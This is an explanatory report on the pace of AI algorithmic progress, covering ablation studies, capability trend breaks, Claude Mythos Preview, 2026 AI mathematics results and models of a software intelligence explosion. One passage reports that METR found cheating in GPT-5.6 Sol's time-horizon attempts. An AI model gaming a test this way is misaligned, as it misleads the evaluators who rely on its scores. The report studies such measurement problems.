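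Collecting and filtering text tends to improve in many small steps, so if data accounts for a large share of progress, less of it can come from single brilliant ideas. But Patel and Han used at most 10^19 arithmetic operations per training run, far fewer than a frontier model takes. They point out that many changes to training recipes are meant to stop large runs from failing, a benefit that small tests cannot measure.

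### Which inventions made the difference

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold saving to particular inventions. They started with a small, 3.6-million-parameter Transformer. The Transformer is an architecture, or arrangement of computations, that Google researchers published in 2017 and that all current frontier models use. The team then ran ablations, replacing one modern part at a time with an older one and measuring how much more computation the model needed to reach the same accuracy.

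| Modern part | Older part | Saving in computation |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (keeping internal signals in range) before each block | Normalisation after each block | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 times |
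| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation formula | LayerNorm | 1.09 times |
| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | Older schedules | Under 1.05 times |

Even these modest figures overstate the inventions' combined effect. When the team put four older parts back at once, the expected loss based on the separate results was 3.55-fold, but the actual loss was 1.33-fold. Removing one part from a system designed around it does more damage than the part originally contributed. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T.

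The team then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the leading type of language model before 2017, at a series of sizes up to about 29 million parameters. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward, while a Transformer can draw on all the earlier words directly. For both, the error above an unavoidable minimum followed the pattern

error = A × C^(−a)

where *C* is the training computation. The exponent *a* was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's error therefore falls faster as computation grows, and its advantage keeps widening. To reach a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation. To reach a better one, it needed 29 times as much. By these exponents, the advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 each time the Transformer's computation rises tenfold.

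When extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the results imply that advances since the LSTM reduced the computation needed for training by a factor of about 3,360. The switch to the Transformer contributed a factor of 352, a better division of computation between model size and training text contributed 3.7, and everything else in the reconstruction contributed about 2.6. For a training run of 10^16 operations, the total reduction might be only 20-fold. Most of what looked like a steady stream of new algorithms was therefore two inventions becoming more valuable as companies spent more on training.

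A trend in algorithmic efficiency can appear or disappear depending on the baseline. If a company trained the same kind of Transformer every year with a larger budget, its methods would seem to become 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but would not improve at all compared with ordinary Transformers.

The 3,360 figure is uncertain because the team extrapolated its curves to budgets more than ten thousand times larger than those it tested. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The study also ran no experiments on training data or on anything invented after 2023. The finding that two large contributions dominate the total is more certain, because it held when these assumptions were changed.

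### Why a small test can miss a large gain

The clearest example is the rule for dividing a training budget between model size and training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of any extra computation into making the model larger. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that the model and its training text should grow in equal proportion, a rule named after their model Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much computation the newer rule saves, assuming companies had followed the older one exactly. The formula gives almost no saving at 10^19 operations, so a lab that compared the two rules at that scale would have found no reason to switch. The saving grows to a factor of 3.4 at 10^22 operations and about 18 at 10^24.

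A method with a better scaling exponent can perform worse at small scale. Suppose a new architecture matches the old one at 10^18 operations, and its relative efficiency grows by a factor of 2.4 with each tenfold increase in computation. In a small test at 10^16 operations, it would need about six times as much computation as the old architecture, and most teams would drop it. In a full run at 10^24 operations, it would need about 1/200 as much.

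The usual comparison at several sizes guards against this only if the tests are large enough for the trend to stand out from the noise, and large tests are expensive. So companies with big budgets are more likely to notice such an idea, and limited computing power may slow the search for new ones.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) adds that these ideas become easier to find as budgets grow. If nobody had yet invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM about a hundredfold at today's budgets, and somebody would soon notice. So a lab could get a sudden large gain from an idea that had looked useless in small tests, but rivals with similar budgets would probably find it too. A small team is therefore unlikely to hold a long lead, unless Byrnes is right that the missing algorithm needs very little computation.

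### From first prototype to effect

The Transformer is the best candidate for a jump from a single algorithmic advance. On one translation test, a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 model with 61 times less computation. Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper estimates that the Transformer reduced the computation needed for language modelling 7.2-fold, with a range of 3.3 to 46, equivalent to nearly two years of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a larger gain, about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets, but they compared the Transformer with a basic LSTM, not improved versions.

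At the 8.4-month halving time, a 77-fold gain equals more than four years of algorithmic progress. But capability also rises with physical computing power, which was growing about fourfold a year. Against the combined trend, the gain equals less than two years of progress. That is still a jump by this report's definition, but far smaller than those AI Impacts called large.

The Transformer also took years to have much effect outside research. GPT-2, published two years later, had a time horizon of two seconds. There is also little sign that the Transformer lastingly changed the pace of progress. The 2024 study tested whether the rate of algorithmic progress changed at the start of a chosen year, and found a clear difference for 2017 but only slight ones for nearby years. The study found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but said that a smaller one might not show up in its data.

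Mixture-of-experts models arrived even more slowly. These models contain many sub-networks, called "experts", but use only a few for each word, so they can be very large without a matching rise in computation. Google researchers published a huge language model of this kind in January 2017. OpenAI was rumoured to have used the method in GPT-4 in 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it in its V3 model at the end of 2024.

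Gundlach and colleagues, relying on earlier studies, credit the method with a gain of at most 2-fold. Forethought cites two studies that give gains of 7-fold at 10^22 operations and 20-fold at 10^20, and in both the advantage grows with scale. These estimates differ too much to establish the size of the gain. The benefit was spread over seven or eight years, and no single release in that time stood out because of it.

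Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, took effect fastest. Google researchers showed in January 2022 that language models solve more problems when prompted to work step by step. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train this behaviour in its first reasoning model, o1, released in September 2024. Anson Ho and colleagues estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on tests of hard science questions and competition mathematics. That equals one year of progress at Ho's preferred rate of tenfold a year, but more than two years at the older estimate. The models also use much more computation to answer, so part of the gain shifts computation from training to use.

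The training method probably could not have worked much earlier, because reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce unless the model sometimes succeeds. Suppose a model gets 64 attempts at a problem. If its success rate is 1 in 10,000, it has less than a 1% chance of solving the problem. At a success rate of 1%, the chance is 47%, and at 5% it is 96%. A fairly small improvement in the underlying model can therefore make a useless training method productive. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that reinforcement learning began to work partly because LLMs had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. Forethought also suspects that the method's gains depend on scale, but says that nobody has measured this cleanly.

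This looks like a critical level of the kind Yudkowsky describes, but crossing it did not produce one enormous leap. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of gains from further training alone. Benchmark trends sped up in 2024, around the time these models appeared, so their effect looks more like an acceleration than a jump. The advance was also hard to keep to one company, since DeepSeek came close to o1 within months.

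### How often such ideas come

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) names the Transformer and mixture-of-experts models as rare "eureka" moments, and says that "paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart" while most progress is incremental. But Google researchers published the Transformer only five months after their large mixture-of-experts model. The claim is more accurate for the dates when such ideas began to change the leading models. Counting reasoning models, there have been about three such advances in a decade, which is too few to predict when the next will come.

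Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* quotes a 2025 passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that frontier labs often find savings of about a factor of 1.2, sometimes 2, and "every once in a while" about 10. He guessed that these savings combined to about a factor of 4 a year. At that rate, one of the rare tenfold savings equals about 20 months of progress. A lab that found one and could use it at once would make a real jump, but a far smaller one than Byrnes predicts.

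Byrnes thinks Amodei's yearly rate is too high. He roughly estimates that the core learning algorithm, excluding the Transformer, has improved less than tenfold since 2018. He suspects Amodei counts some gains twice, for example when engineers restore the efficiency that a larger cluster of chips had lost.

Byrnes sees this slow record as mild support for his theory. If years of tinkering add so little to a good algorithm, a new one should also come close to its limits soon after it is discovered. But the Transformer's early versions were very weak, and companies needed years of growth in computing power and data to reach the design's full potential. Byrnes's prediction therefore depends heavily on his guess that a brain-like system would need little of either, and no working system yet supports that guess.

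Other researchers share Byrnes's doubts about LLMs but not his whole forecast. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), from the news site Transformer, reports that scaling shows little sign of failing, yet some of the field's leading figures consider it a dead end. One of them, Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, said that scaling LLMs alone would not produce human-level AI. Anthropic also allows that progress might stall until someone finds a successor to the Transformer. If the successor behaves like the Transformer, it will look only modestly better at first and pull ahead as budgets grow, giving outsiders some years to notice. If Byrnes is right, it will instead do little of interest until shortly before it overtakes everything else.

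## Capability trends and the jumps that appear in them

Outsiders can notice that a new method is outperforming others only if they understand the overall trend well enough to see a departure from it. Researchers have reported several such departures since 2022. In the earliest, individual skills seemed to appear suddenly as models grew.

### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small ones would not have predicted it. They listed dozens of such abilities. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 could barely do three-digit addition, but accuracy jumped in the version with 13 billion parameters. If capability in general behaved like this, a lab that trained a somewhat larger model might get powerful skills it had not planned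 for.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the suddenness came from the scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in the BIG-bench collection showed up under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for each correct digit, its arithmetic improved smoothly with size.

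The same effect can make AI seem suddenly useful for a long task that one mistake would ruin. If the success rate on each of ten independent steps rises from 80% to 95%, the success rate on the whole task rises from about 11% (0.80^10) to about 60% (0.95^10).

Later work suggests that some thresholds may be real. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predict text rather than by size. On some tests, including school mathematics problems, models did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even under smoother scoring. Since prediction error falls predictably, a lab can partly foresee when a model will reach that level. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that extra training on a task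 made the skill appear in weaker models. They used this to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the skill.

Luck can also produce a jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many small models that differed only in their random starting values. Some learned a skill and others did not, and larger size mainly changed the odds of learning it. A lab that trains one huge model sees only one of the possible outcomes.

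### A faster trend since 2024

An index built from dozens of benchmarks smooths out such thresholds, because models cross them at different times. Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in its index, the ECI, by fitting a line that can bend once:

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here *t* is the date and τ is the date of the bend. The frontier gains *b* points a year before the bend and *b* + *c* after it. Of 5,000 candidate dates for τ, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest total squared error. The frontier gained 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration.

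The data covered 149 models, but the line is based on only the 17 that set a new record. A search like this will also find a "best" bend in data that has none, since extra parameters can only improve the fit. Epoch AI therefore compared the bent line with a straight one on two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. The bent line did better on both, by 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1, and in 80% to 90% of trials on resampled data. The date of the bend and the size of the speed-up are less certain, with 90% ranges of March 2023 to August 2024 for the date and a factor of 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up.

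A single line with a bend in it may also be the wrong way to describe the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and judged each by how well it predicted the results of later models left out of the fit. Progress had sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best predictor overall was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

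The best description of what happened in 2024 includes both a jump and an acceleration, but several smooth curves described individual measures nearly as well. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as heavier reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, so the data cannot isolate the cause.

The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions labs have not been training for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. But the three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so the acceleration may be weaker in other kinds of work.

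METR's time horizon has a similar history. The original trend doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three starting dates, on the original tasks and on an enlarged set:

| Models released from | 170 original tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Progress looks faster when measured from a later starting date, as it would if it were accelerating. But it also looks faster when measured with METR's enlarged task suite, even though the models tested on the old and new suites largely overlap. The enlarged suite lowered the time horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line between them steeper. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the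 rest.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's scale, between about 2 and 30 minutes, cannot explain the acceleration. By METR's original estimates, the frontier rose from 5 minutes in March 2023 to 30 minutes in October 2024, crossing most of that stretch. Further doublings should then have been harder, but they came just as fast, so the distortion probably hides some of the acceleration.

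*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time is more stable because it depends on the ratios between horizons. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. The analysis could not test whether METR had given its hardest tasks to its best people, which would also affect the doubling time.

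### Why a single release is hard to read

A claim that one model jumped ahead of the trend depends on the horizon estimates for individual models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2 two months earlier. With horizons doubling every 131 days, it was about two and a half months ahead of the trend. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's uncertainty range ran from 5 to 66 hours. A METR researcher told Lee that adding or removing one task could move the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

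Near the end of the scale, the horizon estimate can behave strangely. A METR staff member recalculated it as if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, and the horizon *fell* from 12 hours to 9 (METR, 2026). Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, which lengthens the estimated horizon. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon to about 7 hours, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of AI research engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

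METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 228-task suite. Cheating also makes the results less reliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol when it counted attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

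*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, using a new suite that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. This isn't a new break in the trend, because a horizon of 12 hours in February, doubling every 131 days, would reach 40 hours in late September.

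### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented candidate for a capability jump inside one company. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, because it was so good at breaking into software. Its system card, the report that accompanies a new model, included the first results from Anthropic's capability index, the AECI.

Scores for Anthropic's record-setting models rose in a fairly straight line through Opus 4.6, by 13.6 points a year. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that line in its system card for Opus 4.7, or about five months ahead at the old rate. This jump is modest compared with the Transformer, which researchers credit with years of algorithmic progress.

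The more widely quoted figures are ratios of slopes, which can make the event look larger. Anthropic fitted a line with one break, tried the break at each of the three previous models, and found that progress after the break was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind these ratios. Progress goes from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6.

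The larger ratio comes from two models released two months apart. If Anthropic had announced the second model two months later, the slope between them would have been half as steep. One high score can show how far a model is from the trend, but it can't establish a new rate of progress. Even the distance is uncertain, because most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score has wide error bars.

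Opus 4.7 followed nine days later and was only 1.0 point above the old line, within the margin of error. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026) ranked it level with the best models from OpenAI and Google on an independent index. The next model, Opus 4.8, also scored below Mythos Preview. On a reduced set of 11 evaluations, Anthropic scored Opus 4.7 at 154.1, Opus 4.8 at 155.5 and Mythos Preview at 158.3.

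These results suggest that the gain came from something particular to Mythos Preview. The obvious candidate is its size. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, takes this view in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, and according to leaked information, the model belongs to a new tier larger than Opus. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that training took about 10^27 operations. That is roughly in line with the industry's long-term trend, though it could still have been a big step for Anthropic.

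Anthropic gives a different but compatible explanation. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time. It kept the details secret and admitted that this was the evidence it was least able to support in public. A new method may have made a larger model worth training, in which case size and human research both contributed, as they did with the Transformer.

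The jump could come from tuning to internal tests, since most of the benchmarks in the AECI are Anthropic's own, and Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. Outside evidence makes it unlikely that tuning explains the whole jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, many of them from other organisations, into an index. These benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit known software flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

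The jump looks smaller in general capability. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's public scale in August 2025. At the industry's trend of 15.5 points a year, scores would reach about 163 in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 came out and scored 162.5. Even if Mythos Preview was already that good in April, it was only about two months ahead of the trend. Anthropic had also been slightly behind in November 2025, when Opus 4.5 scored four points lower than Gemini 3 Pro, so part of its later jump may have been the company catching up and then taking the lead.

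The largest leaps were on tasks with an all-or-nothing result. Anthropic asked several models to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and recorded partial control of the program as well as complete success:

| Model | At least partial control | Full working attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.2% | 1.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 86.8% | 70.8% |

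Mythos Preview is one more step up in the middle column, and only the right-hand column makes it look like it has a new ability. Schaeffer and colleagues described this pattern, but scoring does not explain all of the jump. Opus 4.8 turned about one in eight of its partial successes into full attacks, while Mythos Preview turned about four in five. The right-hand column is also the one that matters to anyone defending a browser.

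Of the possible explanations for Mythos Preview's jump, AI-driven research would matter most for a software intelligence explosion, but the jump offers little support for it. Earlier, weaker models would have had to speed up the research, and Anthropic's staff said those models had not. Opus 4.7 came too soon afterwards to show whether Mythos Preview itself sped up research. METR has since estimated that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic, but a lasting speedup should show up over many releases, not as one model above the trend followed by a return to it.

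Money also enlarged the effect. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, so older models may have been able to find some of the additional vulnerabilities with the same budget. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software.

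### Mathematics in 2026

The change in mathematics looked even more abrupt, and it too could reflect a jump, a threshold or extra spending. In the summer of 2025, AI systems' leading achievement in mathematics was a gold-medal score in an Olympiad for school pupils. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and thought that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026).

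On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. It proves that the standard equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026), recounts that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. The question had been open since the late 1970s. The result means that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a number defined from a square table of numbers.

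Calling this a jump requires a measure with an earlier trend. The number of famous problems solved by AI stayed at zero for decades and then rose several times in seven months, but such a count can stay at zero while the underlying ability improves. Aeroplanes, for example, could set no transatlantic speed records until their range was long enough for the crossing. The closest equivalent to range for AI is the mathematics index in Epoch AI's April 2026 study. The index had been rising faster since reasoning models appeared, which is a reason to expect AI to cross thresholds quickly. However, its data ended just before the first of these results, so it cannot show whether progress departed from the trend after April.

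A proof is an extreme case of all-or-nothing scoring, because one false step makes it invalid. In practice, proofs are more forgiving than the ten-step task, since a model can find and repair its mistakes. They also require ideas, which an error count doesn't measure. Even so, if errors fell steadily, years of failure would be followed by a rapid series of successes.

Spending has a similar effect. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, OpenAI used 880,000 agent-hours on Navier–Stokes, or about a century of continuous running. Suppose that each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*. The chance that at least one succeeds is

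1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a single attempt is almost certain to fail, but 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. That figure falls to about 10% if the chance per attempt is 1 in 100,000, and rises to nearly 100% if it is 1 in 1,000. A company can therefore reach a result early by paying for more attempts, provided the model is already good enough to have some chance. Mathematics suits this approach because a computer can pick out a correct proof from thousands of failures.

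Computation alone does not convincingly explain all of the results. Someone used Claude Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. To separate the effect of better models from that of more computation, OpenAI would have to give a model from 2025 the same 10,000 agents and 88 hours.

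People may also have supplied some of the ideas. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the Navier–Stokes result is weaker evidence of what the agents could have found on their own.

A fast but fairly steady trend probably crossed a threshold, and heavy spending produced some of the results sooner. Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP appeared on the same day, which fits this explanation better than a secret leap by one company, although a rival's announcement can also prompt a lab to publish a proof it already has. A real jump in mathematical ability during 2026 remains possible because no published measure covers those months well enough to rule it out.

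How far this carries over to AI research depends on how much of that research a computer can check. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel expects AI development to go the same way. METR's November tests are a reason for caution. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

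## Mathematical models of AI research that speeds itself up

Past trends give little guidance about what would happen if AI systems took over the research that drives those trends. I. J. Good based his prediction of an "intelligence explosion" on a short logical argument. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he concluded that such a machine "could design even better machines" and that human intelligence would fall far behind (quoted in Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

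Good's argument leaves open how fast machines would design better machines. Suppose a machine takes one year to design its successor, the successor takes two years to design the next, and that one takes four. Each machine is cleverer than the last, but progress slows because the difficulty of the design problem grows faster than the machines' ability to solve it.

### The standard model

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the same point with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so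 progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 50% more papers than the one before. The two researchers finish the second doubling in a month and a half. Each doubling takes 75% as long as the last, so in this example progress becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the previous one.

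The economist Charles Jones introduced the standard model in 1995 to explain economic growth. It expresses the same idea as an equation:

dA/dt = δ E^λ A^(1−β)

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, *E* is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by only about 52%, because some of them repeat each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the software's growth rate:

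g = δ E^λ A^(−β)

If β is 1 and effort stays the same, the growth rate halves each time the software doubles in quality. People can keep progress steady only by adding more researchers.

Suppose that AI now does all of the research and the stock of chips is fixed. Each doubling of *A* lets the chips do twice as much research, so effort is proportional to software quality, or E = kA. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

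g = c A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and if λ is smaller, it falls. The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1, continues at the same exponential rate if r is exactly 1, and fades if r is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

For an example, let β be 1, so that λ equals r, and let the first doubling take six months:

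| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| Third | 4.5 | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| Fourth | 4.0 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| Fifth | 3.4 | 6.0 | 10.4 |
| All five | 23 | 30 | 40 |

The three cases are hard to tell apart at first. After a year, the software is 4.5 times as good as at the start if r is 1.2, 4 times if r is 1, and 3.7 times if r is 0.8. Ordinary measurement error could hide differences this small.

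None of the three curves contains a jump, but a curve could seem to contain one if it were observed rarely. Suppose outsiders see the software of the company with r = 1.2 only once a year. It doubles 2.2 times in the first year, 3.1 times in the second and 5.6 times in the third. Outsiders who expected another 3.1 doublings in the third year would conclude that the company had suddenly moved nine or ten months ahead of trend. Staff with monthly readings would see the doubling time shorten gradually during that year, from about three months to a little over one.

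The same curve reaches infinity after 46 months. Something the equation leaves out must slow progress before then, so the model can describe an explosion only until that slowdown begins.

### Estimating r from past research

Researchers do not have to wait for full automation to estimate r. If research effort and software quality both grow at steady rates, the equation balances only when

r = growth rate of software quality / growth rate of research effort

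For example, if software doubles in quality every year while research effort doubles every 18 months, r is 1.5.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applied this approach to three fields, measuring research effort by the number of published papers and software quality by estimates of algorithmic progress. Its central values of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the 90% ranges as 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1.

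Paper counts are a crude measure of research effort, so Ho and Whitfill also used figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. The company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. By that measure, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while the efficiency of language models improved about 3-fold. The resulting r is about 0.96, about half the 1.89 they got for language models by counting papers. The choice of measure alone can therefore move r across the threshold.

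Both measures miss some of the effort behind language models. The Transformer, for example, uses a type of connection that researchers developed for computer vision. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at the labs, so including it would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including those would raise r as well.

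Other errors could make the estimates too high. Chan and colleagues note that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, which made scale-dependent inventions such as the Transformer more valuable. Gains attributed to researchers in past figures may therefore have come partly from having more chips. Ho and Whitfill calculate that a fixed supply of chips for experiments could cut all of their estimates to below 1.

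Eth and Davidson started from an earlier Epoch AI estimate that r is 1.4 for computer vision. They guessed that r is between 1 and 4 after allowing for new abilities and later training, then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed chips. The data are not enough to tell whether r is above 1, and much of the disagreement comes from adjustments that nobody has tested directly.

Progress could still be fast at first if r is below 1. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but the software still becomes about 30 times as good in a little under a year. They think this roughly matches the yearly improvement from software and hardware combined when they wrote.

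The value of r does not determine how quickly progress accelerates, even when it is above 1. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes each doubling take 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half, and a year's progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks.

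That calculation depends on a surprisingly high λ. A value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas the usual assumption is that researchers get in each other's way. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed the same, each doubling would take 89% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would take about three years.

### How many years of progress in one

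*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimates the size of a possible explosion. It starts from the point where a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. By the paper's simple formula, this 900-fold increase in research labour makes software progress only about 15 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by about 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 5.5.

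They also used surveys of AI researchers and other estimates to settle on an initial speed-up of between 2-fold and 32-fold, with a median of 8-fold. The workforce could be larger than they assumed. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's computing power could support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

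To choose a value for r, Davidson and Houlden started with the same estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and doubled it to allow for AI becoming more capable as well as cheaper. They raised it again for improvements after the main training run, lowered it twice because the supply of chips would be fixed, and lowered it once more because the easiest ideas would already be gone. The result was 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Without the doubling for capability, the same steps would give about 0.6, and progress in their central case would fade instead of accelerating.

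Their model also limits how efficient software can become. They guessed that software could become between a million and 10 million billion times as efficient before reaching that limit. As software approaches the limit, r falls to zero, so even a strong explosion eventually slows down.

In 57% of their simulations, AI made at least three years of overall progress within one year, and in 18% it made at least ten years of progress. They think progress is very unlikely to average 30 times its recent rate over a whole year unless AI systems find a radically new approach.

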